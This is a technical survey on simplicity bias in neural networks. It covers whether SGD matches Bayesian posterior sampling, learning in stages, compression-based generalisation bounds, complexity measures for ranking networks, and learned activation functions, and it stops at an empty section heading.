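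## Whether training changes the bias present at initialisation

Most of the evidence for description length, and part of the evidence for smoothness, comes from networks with random weights. This evidence applies to trained networks only if training roughly preserves the bias at initialisation. If training adds a strong bias of its own, a measure could describe $P(f)$ perfectly and still fail to predict which functions networks learn.

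The effect of training is the difference between two distributions from the first section: $P_{SGD}(f \mid S)$, which comes from running SGD, and the Bayesian posterior $P_B(f \mid S)$, which comes from keeping only the random weights that fit the data.

### SGD against random sampling

Sampling random weights until a network fits 10,000 images would take far too long, so Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process instead in their 2021 paper. This is the joint Gaussian distribution that the outputs of a very wide random network follow. Once the outputs on the training images are known, a formula gives the distribution of the outputs on new images. The researchers drew samples from that distribution and kept only the sign of each output.

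In their main test, they trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They used 10,000 training images, stopped as soon as the network made no errors on them, and recorded its answers on 100 test images. They counted each list of 100 answers as one function, so about $10^{30}$ functions were possible. They repeated the training a million times from different random weights and drew a million samples from the Gaussian process.

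The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both training and Gaussian process sampling. The two probabilities for each of these functions typically agreed to within a factor of ten, whereas the average function has a probability of only $10^{-30}$. The trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, and the Gaussian process samples 1.61%.

The match also held, more loosely, for other data and networks. On Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes), the researchers added max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, to a convolutional network. This raised the probability of the most accurate function they found, both in the Gaussian process and after training. For a recurrent network trained on 45,000 IMDb film reviews, they found what they call a reasonable correlation, based on 10,000 runs and 50 test reviews. Both tests used a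 cruder approximation to $P_B$, which may explain the looser match.

With 20% of the MNIST training labels randomised, the trained networks matched the Gaussian process much less closely. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability but only 24.3% of the trained networks'. The trained networks also made more errors, 13.4% compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues suggest that random labels make the probabilities of the fitting functions closer to equal, so other influences on training can have more effect.

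### What a correlation leaves open

Even a perfect correlation would leave room for an added bias from SGD. Suppose that

$$P_{SGD}(f \mid S) \propto P_B(f \mid S)^a.$$

Suppose a function's probability after training is proportional to its probability under random sampling raised to the power $a$. On a logarithmic plot, this relationship is a straight line for any positive $a$, so the logarithms are perfectly correlated. But with $a = 1.5$, a function that is 100 times as probable as another under random sampling is 1,000 times as probable after training. In his thesis, Mingard reports that $a$ is typically 1 or more, so the optimiser tends to strengthen the existing bias.

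If training sharpens the prior, that is a problem for the claim that SGD merely samples from the posterior, but not for complexity measures tested on random weights. Sharpening alone keeps the functions in the same order of probability, so a measure that ranked them correctly before training still does so afterwards. If training also changed the order, a measure that was correct at initialisation could rank the functions wrongly after training.

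Mingard found signs that training changes the bias when he trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The network and its Gaussian process had similar overall accuracy but made errors on different images. The Gaussian process got two of the images wrong about 75% of the time, compared with about 5% for the trained network. Raising a distribution to a single power $a$ can't explain this, because sharpening favours answers that were already common.

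For deep tanh networks with large random weights ($\sigma_w = 5$), samples from the Gaussian process misclassified 41% of MNIST test images, while trained networks misclassified 9.8%. The majority vote of the samples still agreed with that of the trained networks on all but one image. Training in effect removed most of the noise from the prior and kept its average prediction. A complexity measure fitted to individual random functions would therefore make these networks look much worse than they are.

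Differences in training can affect error even when the prior is the same. With the optimiser Adam, the MNIST network's average error was 1.13% when each step used 32 images and 2.67% when it used 512. Mingard and colleagues set out to explain only why networks generalise at all, but a difference of this size matters to someone choosing between two good networks.

### Why SGD might resemble sampling

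One explanation relies on the noise in SGD. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) compares SGD to a particle rolling downhill under random kicks. If the kicks were equally strong in every direction and everywhere in weight space, the particle would eventually visit each region in proportion to its probability under a Bayesian posterior. SGD's noise does not meet this condition. Mingard and colleagues also stopped training at the first perfect fit, which was too early to reach such an equilibrium.

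One explanation uses an analogy with evolution, where a search tends to find common structures first because there are more ways to reach them. If one function occupies $10^{20}$ times as much weight space as another, training probably reaches it from more starting points too, even if the number of starting points is far from proportional to the volume. This heuristic argument predicts a weaker match between the two when the volumes are less unequal, as in the test with random labels.

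### Searching without gradients

A more direct test replaces SGD with a method that uses no gradients. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tests several such methods, including guess-and-check, which draws random weights until the network fits the training data. On small training sets, the networks had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. The paper proposes the volume hypothesis: among weights that fit the data, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that generalise badly.

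They also showed that networks can fit the training data and still fail on test data. In a toy problem with 11 training examples, they changed the loss to reward errors on five test examples, and SGD found such networks. Ordinary training did not find them.

Guess-and-check is practical only for very small training sets. A random function has a 1 in 65,536 chance of fitting 16 examples with two possible labels, and about a 1 in $10^{30}$ chance of fitting 100. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, used guess-and-check and found that the resulting networks generalised worse than those trained by SGD.

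The amount of data may partly explain the disagreement. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) compares SGD with random sampling for three architectures and two datasets, and finds that SGD's advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows. This fits Mingard and colleagues' finding that SGD matched their Gaussian process more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. But the amount of data does not explain why Chiang's group found so little advantage for SGD on small training sets, where the advantage should be largest.

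Architecture matters too. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* studies matrix factorisation, where the model multiplies several matrices to reconstruct one that is only partly known. The paper proves that guess-and-check generalises worse as the matrices become wider, eventually worse than gradient descent, but better as the number of matrices grows. In the linear case, width hurts because the entries of a product of very wide random matrices are almost independent, so the known entries provide almost no information about the missing ones.

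### A guarantee for random weights

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that random sampling can generalise when a small network explains the data. They consider a ReLU network with $W$ units in each of $D$ layers and draw its weights uniformly from all bounded settings that fit the training data. If a network with only $w$ units in each of $d$ layers closely approximates the true function, then with high probability the large network is wrong on at most a fraction of about

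$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

of new inputs, where $n$ is the number of training examples. This leaves out logarithms and some constants. With $w = 5$, $d = 3$, $W = 1{,}000$ and $D = 10$, the numerator is 150,000, while the large network has about nine million weights.

The proof compares the volume of good weight settings with the volume of bad ones that fit the training examples. To contain a working copy of the small network, the large one needs suitable values for the weights leading into $w$ units in each layer, about $wWD$ weights in all. The other weights can take almost any value. If each restricted weight reduces the volume by a factor $q$, good settings occupy at least $q^{-wWD}$ of the space. A setting that is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs fits $n$ random examples with a probability of at most about $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Good settings therefore occupy more volume than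 the bad ones that fit the examples once $\varepsilon n$ is well above $wWD \ln q$.

This theorem gives circuit size some of the support it lacked, because a small network that computes a function guarantees that function a minimum volume, while the coding argument only gave an upper bound on its probability. But the minimum is tiny. In the seven-bit experiments, which used two layers of 40 units, even a small network with one unit per layer restricts about 80 weights. At two or more bits per weight, the guaranteed probability is below $2^{-128}$, the probability each function would have if functions were chosen uniformly. The theorem is therefore about larger networks with plenty of data, and it does not apply to SGD.

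### Learning in stages

Gradient descent can also prefer simple functions because of the route it takes. Consider a network with four weights that computes

$$f(x) = a_1b_1x_1 + a_2b_2x_2,$$

and a target of $3x_1 + x_2$. Suppose the two inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and every weight starts at 0.001. Write $u_i = a_ib_i$ for the network's two slopes and $s_i$ for the target's. With the squared error halved and very small steps, each slope follows

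$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = 2u_i(s_i - u_i).$$

A small slope grows slowly at first, because its rate of growth is proportional to its size. The first slope reaches half its final value at $t = 2.5$ and the second at $t = 6.9$. Between about $t = 2.9$ and $t = 5.8$, the first slope is close to its final value, the second has hardly grown, and the loss barely changes. The network is then close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall in some direction.

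These stages occur because each slope is a product of two weights and the weights start small. If the network had a single weight for each slope, both slopes would reach half their final value together, at about $t = 0.7$. If all four weights started at 1, the second slope would already be correct and there would be no plateau. The target determines the order in which the slopes are learned, because the network treats the two terms alike and its random starting weights do not favour $x_1$ over $x_2$. No measure based on $P(f)$ could therefore predict that order.

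*Saddle-to-saddle dynamics explains a simplicity bias across neural network architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) attributes a simplicity bias in many architectures to training that moves from saddle to saddle. The natural measure here is the number of units a solution uses, since each stage adds one. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) concerns the escape from the first saddle and uses rank instead. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) and *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) describe the order of learning in terms of the statistics of the data. By such a measure, a pattern in single words is simpler than one that depends on several words together. The work on low frequencies described earlier uses another measure.

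The path that training takes sometimes depends on the prior. In the kernel approximation described earlier, for example, the architecture determines before training begins which patterns the network learns quickly.

Learning simple things first also does not necessarily change the final result. In the four-weight example, the data determine both slopes, so training ends at the same function from either starting point. The order matters when the data do not fully determine the function or when training stops early. If one unit is enough to fit the data, training may stop before it adds a second.

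### Losing the dependence on initial weights

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how much the starting point affects a trained network. They multiplied the initial weights of residual networks by factors from 0.1 to 2.5, trained the networks on CIFAR-10 with several optimisers, and compared test accuracy. They used ten random starting points for each setting in the main experiments and completed more than 6,250 training runs overall.

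A nine-layer network trained with plain SGD, a low learning rate and 128 images per step fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale of initial weights. But its test accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest initial weights to 58.6% with the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs left this gap almost unchanged. Under the same conditions, the gap with Adam was only 4.3 percentage points. The gap disappeared and accuracy reached 94.2% with standard, well-tuned SGD, which included momentum, weight decay and a learning rate 100 times as high.

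Das and colleagues explain this with the network $f(x) = abx$, which is even smaller than the four-weight example. Without weight decay, training in infinitely small steps never changes $a^2 - b^2$, so the final weights always depend on the initial ones. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ shrinks this quantity as $e^{-2\lambda t}$. How far it shrinks therefore depends on $\lambda$ times the sum of the learning rates over all steps, rather than on the number of epochs. In the experiments with 128 images per step, the gap was 17.4 points when this product was about 0.94 and below one point when it was about 4.7.

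They conclude that in practice the important simplicity bias comes from regularisation during training, not from the prior. Their experiments do not fully support this, because they varied the size of the weights but did not measure the complexity of any function. The networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread, so multiplying the preceding weights by a constant leaves the normalised output essentially unchanged. Networks with small and large initial weights therefore have nearly the same prior over functions.

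The scale does change how training proceeds. In a normalised layer, weights 25 times as large have gradients 1/25 as large, so the relative change from a plain SGD step is 1/625 as large. This probably explains much of the gap in test accuracy. The experiments are strong evidence that the prior alone cannot predict test accuracy, since networks with nearly identical priors differed by 26 points. They do not show that good training removes the architecture's preference for some functions over others, because every network in the comparison shared that preference.

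### Features that random weights do not provide

Training can also change a network's features, the intermediate quantities it uses to compute its answer. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) compare each network with a kernel method that approximates it but keeps the network's features from initialisation. They define the feature learning gap as the kernel method's test error minus the network's.

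One of their tests uses staircase functions, such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, where each term can add a variable to an earlier one. As the previous section explained, the parity of several balanced bits gives no sign of progress until a learner has found all of them. A staircase function shows progress at each step, so a network can find $x_1$ first and build on it. With about 1,000 or more training examples, the networks' errors were orders of magnitude lower than those of the kernel methods. On CIFAR-10, the two performed similarly up to about 10,000 examples.

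The staircase above has the same Fourier degree as the parity of three bits, so degree does not explain this advantage, which arises during training because the lower-degree terms help a network find the higher-degree one. A measure based only on random weights would not account for this effect.

However, a larger change in the features does not guarantee better results. Göring and colleagues trained networks on true labels and on shuffled labels, which make generalisation impossible. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the kernel changed by similar amounts in both cases. On staircase functions, the true labels at first seemed to produce a larger change, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference and had little effect on the test error. Feature learning in this sense is therefore not a simplicity measure, and we cannot tell from how far a network has moved from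 its prior whether it has moved towards a better function.

### What each measure depends on

The measures are not equally exposed to these effects, because their support comes from different stages. The table lists the main support for each.

| Measure | Random weights | Path of training | Final minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | Coding bound and sampling of small networks | Little direct support | Smallest norm in looped networks |
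| Circuit or network size | Volume guarantee of Madhow and Wang | Stages that add units | Jacot's bounds for residual networks |
| DNF length | Loose relation in discrete networks | Little direct support | Weight decay in discrete networks |
| Smoothness | Low sensitivity of wide ReLU networks | Low frequencies first | Sensitive transformers have sharp minima |
| Entropy | Perceptron theorem | Little direct support | Little direct support |
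| The network's own measure | $P(f)$ by definition | Little direct support | Volume around trained weights |

The case for entropy and description length depends most on the assumption that training preserves the prior. This assumption is reasonable for wide networks trained on clean, simple data, where Mingard and colleagues found that training closely matched random sampling, but doubtful for staircase functions or noisy labels. The results for description length and DNF length at the final minimum require a penalty on the weights and a training method that gets close to the smallest norm. Smoothness has support at all three stages, so it is the measure least likely to fail if training departs from random sampling.

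## How well the measures predict test error on real data

Functions like parity, on which the measures disagree, rarely occur in practice. Most people train networks on photographs, text or tables and test them on held-out examples from the same source. On such data, a complexity measure could be used to put an upper limit on the test error, pick the better of two networks, or predict which function a network will learn. A measure that works for one of these purposes may not work for the others.

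### The case that the choice hardly matters

By the no-free-lunch theorem, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on unseen examples across all possible labellings, as in the 3-bit example at the start. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, accept the theorem but argue that it has little to do with real problems. Nearly all possible datasets are incompressible, so the average is taken almost entirely over data that nobody encounters.

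They first compressed real data, both in its original order and after shuffling it. A collection of Amazon reviews took up 393 MB after compression with the standard program bzip2, or 837 MB if it was shuffled first. A collection of speech recordings took up 8.36 GB after compression, or 9.69 GB if it was shuffled first. The data therefore contain structure that shuffling destroys.

For test error, the labels matter more than the inputs. A trained classifier gives each possible label a probability, and, as in the coding argument described earlier, probable labels can have short code words. One can therefore describe the labels by sending the classifier first and the code words after it. If $K(Y|X)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the labels from the inputs, then

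$$\frac{K(Y|X)}{n} \le \frac{CE}{\ln 2} + \frac{K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p) + c}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $CE$ is the average cross-entropy loss of the classifier $p$, and $c$ is a small constant. Listing the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 directly takes about 166,000 bits. With a loss of 0.3, the code words take about 21,600 bits, so the method saves space if the classifier itself fits into about 18 kB. Goldblum and colleagues achieved savings on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and on most of the tables they tried. With random labels, such savings are almost impossible.

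Goldblum and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on tables of data, such as records of airline delays. Each column became one pixel of an image, so neighbouring pixels were not necessarily related. The networks still generalised well, and a bound on test error based on their compressed size came close to the actual error. They conclude that a preference for low complexity explains almost all of this success.

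Wilson (2025), one of Goldblum's co-authors, generalises the argument in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. He recommends what he calls a soft inductive bias, where a model can fit almost anything but favours simple solutions when several fit. One of his examples is the polynomial $\sum_j w_j x^j$ with the penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$, where $\gamma > 1$. With $\gamma = 2$, the penalty on a coefficient of $x^{10}$ is 512 times the penalty on the same coefficient of $x$. The model finds the line if the data lie on one, but it can also fit pure noise. Wilson compared a 15th-order polynomial with this kind of penalty to an ordinary 15th-order polynomial and a 2nd-order one. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others on three target functions and at every size of training set.

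Goldblum and colleagues similarly combined GoogLeNet, a fairly small convolutional image classifier, with a large vision transformer, and penalised reliance on the transformer. The combination matched the better of the two networks on both CIFAR-10, where it scored 93.9%, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where it scored 81.1%. On CIFAR-100 it scored 72.0%, about three points below GoogLeNet alone.

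The measures of simplicity in these examples are compressed size, polynomial degree and reliance on a large network. Preferring simplicity helped in all three cases, as one would expect if real data are simple on many measures at once. The frequency measurements by Xu and colleagues, described earlier, are consistent with this, since low frequencies dominated the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

However, the argument mostly compares real data with random data, which almost any sensible measure can distinguish, so it doesn't show that all preferences for simplicity work equally well. The vision transformer scored only 72.0% on CIFAR-10, nearly 22 points below GoogLeNet, although by Goldblum and colleagues' argument both networks favour simple functions. The pixel shuffle described earlier takes less than 1 kB to specify for MNIST, so it barely changes the task's description length, but it has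 a large effect on a convolutional network.

### Language models before and after training

If real data are simple, a network biased towards simple data should have an advantage. Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, for this bias using number sequences generated by short formulas. For example, the formula $(2+i) \times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of its shortest formula. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose, and the bias towards simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of the model.

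GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so they also tested copies of GPT-2 with random weights. Each model generated 100,000 binary strings, each 100 symbols long. The complexity of a string was the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Complexity averaged 98.36 for strings of coin tosses and 98.00 for strings from the smallest untrained model. With so many strings, this difference is almost certainly not due to chance, but it is less than half a per cent.

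The measure partly explains the small difference. A single wrong symbol can raise the complexity of a repeating string from 2 to about 50 if it is in the middle, and to nearly 100 if it is close to either end, so the test misses most imperfect repetition. On strings of ten symbols, the untrained models favoured simple strings much more clearly and could also continue them better than chance.

Training had a far larger effect on the longer strings. It lowered their average complexity to 60.81 for the smallest model and 46.34 for the largest. In this test, most of the preference for repetition came from the training text rather than the architecture. The result supports the claim that trained language models favour simple sequences, but it is weak evidence that models with random weights already do so to a useful degree.

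### The critical sample ratio

For image classifiers, the Oxford group measured complexity with the critical sample ratio, which is the share of images that the network labels differently from some other input within a fixed distance $r$. When the ratio is low, most images are at least $r$ away from a decision boundary.

Valle Pérez and colleagues randomly set the weights of a four-layer convolutional network 250 times and recorded how each resulting network labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They estimated the probability of each labelling with a Gaussian process. Labellings with a lower critical sample ratio were more probable, and the correlation was strong. This extended their result for Boolean functions to realistic inputs, but only for untrained networks.

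Mingard and colleagues connected the critical sample ratio to test error in their 2023 preprint. As in their Boolean experiments, they weakened the bias of fully connected tanh networks by increasing $\sigma_w$, the spread of the random weights. Test error increased with $\sigma_w$ on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. In a ten-layer network, raising $\sigma_w$ from 1 to 2 also made random functions with a high ratio much more common.

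They also trained 1,000 networks to fit 1,000 MNIST images perfectly and tested them on 1,000 others. With correct labels, the networks with the stronger simplicity bias did much better. When the researchers corrupted 25% or 50% of the training labels, the gap narrowed, as it had for complex Boolean targets.

This is some of the best evidence that simplicity bias affects test error on real images, because the experimenters changed the bias themselves. But like the Boolean network results, it does little to show which measure is right, because a larger $\sigma_w$ makes functions both less smooth and less compressible. The preprint did not test a competing measure on the same image classifiers.

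### Bounding the error by compressing the network

A generalisation bound is a guarantee that the error on new examples is probably below some limit. The version that Wilson recommends starts with a prior $P(h)$, which divides a total probability of 1 among all the functions a learner could choose. One must fix it before seeing the data. Then, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, every function $h$ satisfies

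$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}},$$

where $\hat{R}(h)$ is the error on $n$ training examples and $R(h)$ the expected error on new ones.

The proof starts with a single function chosen in advance. The chance that its training error is more than $t$ below its true error is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting $e^{-2nt^2}$ equal to $\delta P(h)$, the function's share of the permitted failure probability, and solving for $t$ gives the bound for that function. The shares add up to at most $\delta$, so the bound holds for all functions at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, including the one that training finds.

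Description length provides a prior. If a compressed file of $C$ bits specifies the network, one can choose the prior so that

$$\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} \le C\ln 2 + 2\ln C.$$

Suppose a network gets 2% of 50,000 training images wrong after compression and fits into 1 kB, or 8,000 bits. With $\delta = 0.05$, the terms under the square root add up to about 5,566. Dividing by 100,000 and taking the square root gives 0.236. Adding the 2% training error, we get a test error below 25.6% with 95% confidence. If the compressed network takes up 100 kB instead, the square root exceeds 1 and the bound is vacuous, meaning it guarantees nothing useful. Even a network with no training errors must fit into about 14.6 kB for the guaranteed error on ten classes to drop below 90%, the error rate of random guessing.

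Ordinary weight files are far too large for this, so Goldblum and colleagues trained networks in random subspaces, where a few hundred or a few thousand adjustable numbers determine all the weights. They also rounded those numbers to save more space.

The bounds can be surprisingly tight. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6%, with at least 95% confidence. The simple formula above would give that figure only if a network with no training errors were compressed to less than 500 bytes. Tighter formulas help, and researchers often tune the prior on part of the training set, as Goldblum and colleagues note. A description relative to such a prior leaves out the information the prior gained from that data, so a tight bound of this kind is a valid guarantee but doesn't show that the whole function has a short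 description.

A good bound shows that the learned function is simple in some chosen code, but it does not show that networks are biased towards short descriptions or explain why training found that function. As Wilson points out, the prior in the formula need not be the one that the network uses. A prior based on circuit size or DNF length would also give a valid guarantee, though it might be looser.

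Local smoothness alone gives poor bounds when the input has many dimensions. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider a prior that favours functions that are nearly constant over short distances but otherwise unrestricted. If each of $d$ dimensions is two such distances long, the input space has $2^d$ cells, and each can take either label. With 20 dimensions, specifying one function takes about a million bits, far too many for a useful bound from 50,000 examples.

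### A bound from the network's own prior

The network's own prior can replace the file size. Valle Pérez and colleagues used $P(S)$, the total prior probability of all functions that fit a training set $S$ of $m$ examples. For a learner that samples from the Bayesian posterior, the expected error $\varepsilon$ satisfies, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

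If all labellings were equally probable, $P(S)$ would be $2^{-m}$ and the bound would be about 50%, the error rate of random guessing. The researchers estimated $P(S)$ with Gaussian processes for 10,000 images from each of three datasets, merging the ten classes into two groups of five. They compared the bounds with the errors of networks trained by SGD.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
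| Convolutional network: test error | 2.3% | 7.1% | 32.0% |
| Convolutional network: bound | 13.4% | 17.5% | 48.5% |
| Fully connected network: test error | 3.1% | 7.0% | 34.1% |
| Fully connected network: bound | 16.9% | 18.8% | 51.8% |

The bound of 13.4% implies a $P(S)$ of about $10^{-620}$, far larger than the $10^{-3010}$ that a uniform prior would give. The bounds were several times higher than the test error on MNIST, but they ranked the three datasets correctly for both networks. They also rose with the test error as the researchers randomised more of the labels. The bounds were lower for the convolutional network on all three datasets. Its test error was also lower on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the two networks had nearly the same test error on Fashion-MNIST.

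Some of this success depends on the assumed spread of the random weights. With a different spread, the fully connected network's bound was higher for MNIST than for Fashion-MNIST, which is the wrong order. When the researchers used the spread they measured in trained networks, the bounds were above 50% even for clean labels. The guarantee also applies to SGD only to the extent that SGD behaves like posterior sampling.

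### Bounds for large language models

Language models make the calculation harder because their loss has no upper limit and the words in a text are not independent. Researchers have adapted the bounds to both problems and, according to Wilson, now have non-vacuous bounds for models with billions of weights. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2024) gives such bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights.

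A rough calculation shows why size need not hurt. Suppose developers train on 20 tokens (words or parts of words) for each weight, and each weight takes 2 bits after compression. If we could treat tokens as independent examples, the square root in the compression bound would be about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2}{2 \times 20}} \approx 0.19,$$

multiplied by the range of the loss. This value is the same for a model with a million weights and one with a hundred billion, because the file and the training data grow together. If larger models also lose less accuracy when compressed, their bounds improve with size. Wilson reports that recent bounds do get tighter for larger models, and that work by Finzi and colleagues from 2025 connects them to the observed relation between a model's size, its training data and its loss.

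These bounds apply to the average loss on text from the same source as the training data, so a model can satisfy them and still get a particular kind of question wrong every time.

### Ranking networks

People who build networks usually want to know which of several good networks is better. A bound that is ten percentage points too high can help explain why networks generalise at all, but it doesn't help in choosing between networks whose errors differ by one point.

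In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 complexity measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks, trained with different widths, depths, learning rates and other settings. They compared pairs of networks to see whether the one with the higher complexity also had the larger gap between training and test performance. A measure's score is the share of pairs it orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly, so a measure that gets 80% of pairs right scores 0.6. They also compared networks that differed in only one setting, in case a measure merely tracked something like depth.

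Several measures based on weight norms predicted test error poorly, and some tended to rank networks in the wrong order. Measures of sharpness, which depend on how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly, were among the best predictors.

Dziugaite and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) objected that a measure with a good average can still fail completely under particular conditions. They scored each measure by its worst result across many kinds of comparison, rather than its average, and found that none did better than chance.

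Later work has weakened the case for sharpness. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko et al., 2023) found that sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation in modern networks, including transformers, and often reflected training settings such as the learning rate. The usual measures of sharpness also have a basic flaw, because they can change when the network's function does not. This happens, for example, if one layer's weights are multiplied by ten and the next layer's are divided by ten in a ReLU network without threshold terms.

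Wilson agrees that flatness is not the only influence on generalisation but does not think the connection is accidental. He uses a related quantity, effective dimensionality,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions and $\alpha$ is a constant. With $\alpha = 1$, curvatures of 100, 10, 0.1 and 0.001 give about 2, because only two directions curve strongly. In a family of residual networks trained on CIFAR-100, effective dimensionality and test loss fell together as the networks became wider, once they were wide enough to fit the training data. The measure thus ranked networks of different widths correctly within one family.

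Jiang's and Dziugaite's groups could not test true program length or smallest circuit size, because no one can calculate either for such networks. Their results therefore count only against some convenient substitutes for those measures.

For most practical choices, a held-out validation set makes a complexity measure unnecessary, and no complexity measure has ranked networks as reliably. Goldblum and colleagues consider choosing among 100 million models with 20,000 validation examples. If each model has a prior of $10^{-8}$, the formula above guarantees with 99% confidence that the chosen model's true error is at most 2.4 percentage points above its validation error (the paper prints 3.4, but its formula gives 2.4).

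### Predicting the function

Very many different functions can satisfy even a low bound on the error. An error rate of 16.6% on 10,000 test images means 1,660 mistakes, which can fall on the images in more than $10^{1900}$ ways. Two networks with equal test error can therefore compute very different functions, as Mingard found when he compared a small convolutional network with its Gaussian process on CIFAR-10.

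Only the network's own prior has come close to predicting individual functions on real data. In the 2021 experiments described in the previous section, it predicted most of the labellings that SGD found for 100 MNIST images, and roughly how often SGD found each one. This worked for wide networks and clean labels. Frequency has predicted the order in which networks learn parts of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 labels, but not the final label they give each image.

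The following table lists what each measure has achieved on real data.

| Measure | Bounding the error | Ranking networks | Predicting the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length, as compressed file size | Yes, for image classifiers and language models | Not reliably | No |
| Circuit size and DNF length | Not calculated | Not calculated | No |
| Smoothness, including critical sample ratio | Poor bounds from local smoothness alone | Matches the effect of changing $\sigma_w$ | Only the order of learning |
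| Weight norm | Too loose in early work | Often wrong in the 2019 comparison | No |
| Sharpness and effective dimensionality | Only as part of other bounds | Within some families of networks | No |
| The network's own prior | Yes, for small image tasks | Orders datasets better than architectures | Partly, for wide networks on MNIST |

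## Where the choice of bias changes results in practice

Most of the evidence in the previous section came from photographs and text, which ordinary networks handle well. If the choice of bias matters in practice, the effect should appear on problems these networks handle badly, where a different bias might do better.

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for problems where the choice of bias changes results by varying only the activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input, such as ReLU or tanh. *Neural Redshift* had already traced much of the bias towards slowly varying functions to ReLU, so replacing ReLU changes the bias and leaves the rest of the network as it was.

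### Learning the activation function

The learned activation function is a curve through about 50 points, evenly spaced between −5 and 5, whose heights can take any value, so it can be smooth, jagged or wavy. An inner loop keeps the curve fixed and trains a network from random weights on part of the training data. An outer loop then adjusts the curve to lower the loss on the held-out data. Each round uses new weights and a new split of the data, so the final curve has to work across many training runs.

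The procedure does not aim for complex functions. It only improves predictions on held-back examples, and Teney and colleagues measured complexity afterwards. They followed each network's output along straight lines between pairs of training examples and added up its rises and falls:

$$TV(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}} \sum_i |f(x_{i+1}) - f(x_i)|.$$

An output that rises once from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1, and one that switches between 0 and 1 seven times has a total variation of 7. Total variation is a smoothness measure that closely tracks average frequency.

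On image classification, ReLU was already close to the best. The learned curves gave only slight gains on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and almost none on MNIST. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a smoothed version almost identical to the widely used activation function GeLU. When it started from a flat line, it ended at a short burst of waves that looks nothing like ReLU but worked equally well.

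The researchers then turned the same images into a regression task, where the network has a single output and must give the class as a number. In their plots, accuracy on MNIST lies between about 94% and 97% for classification, but only between about 45% and 75% for regression. A likely reason is that the order of the digits has nothing to do with their shapes. A 4 and a 9 can look alike, yet their outputs must differ by 5. Learned activations clearly beat ReLU on the regression task, and networks with higher total variation were more accurate. But total variation did not fully explain accuracy, because on SVHN, networks with ReLU and with learned activations differed in accuracy even when they had the same total variation.

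The gains were also large on algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 27. ReLU networks often "grok" such tasks, meaning they fit the training data early but generalise only after much longer training. With a learned activation, the network converged about ten times faster on the addition task, and the delay almost disappeared. The learned activations resembled sine waves, with a different frequency for each divisor.

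Teney's group also learned a single activation function for 22 algorithmic tasks together. It scored 61.5% on average, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. The scores are relative to the best result on each task and measure speed on the easy tasks and accuracy on the hard ones. However, some networks with learned activations lost test accuracy when training continued, whereas ReLU networks that had generalised kept theirs.

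The comparison with ReLU slightly favors the method, because it fits about 50 extra numbers to each dataset over many training runs. But the same extra tuning barely improved results on image classification, so tuning alone is unlikely to explain the gains elsewhere.

For the algorithmic tasks, the choice of measure would have affected the network's design. Sensitivity gives a reason to replace ReLU, because changing either `a` or `b` in `(a+b)%27` always changes the answer. Program length and circuit size give no such reason, because the program is very short and a small circuit can compute it.

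### Tables and decision trees

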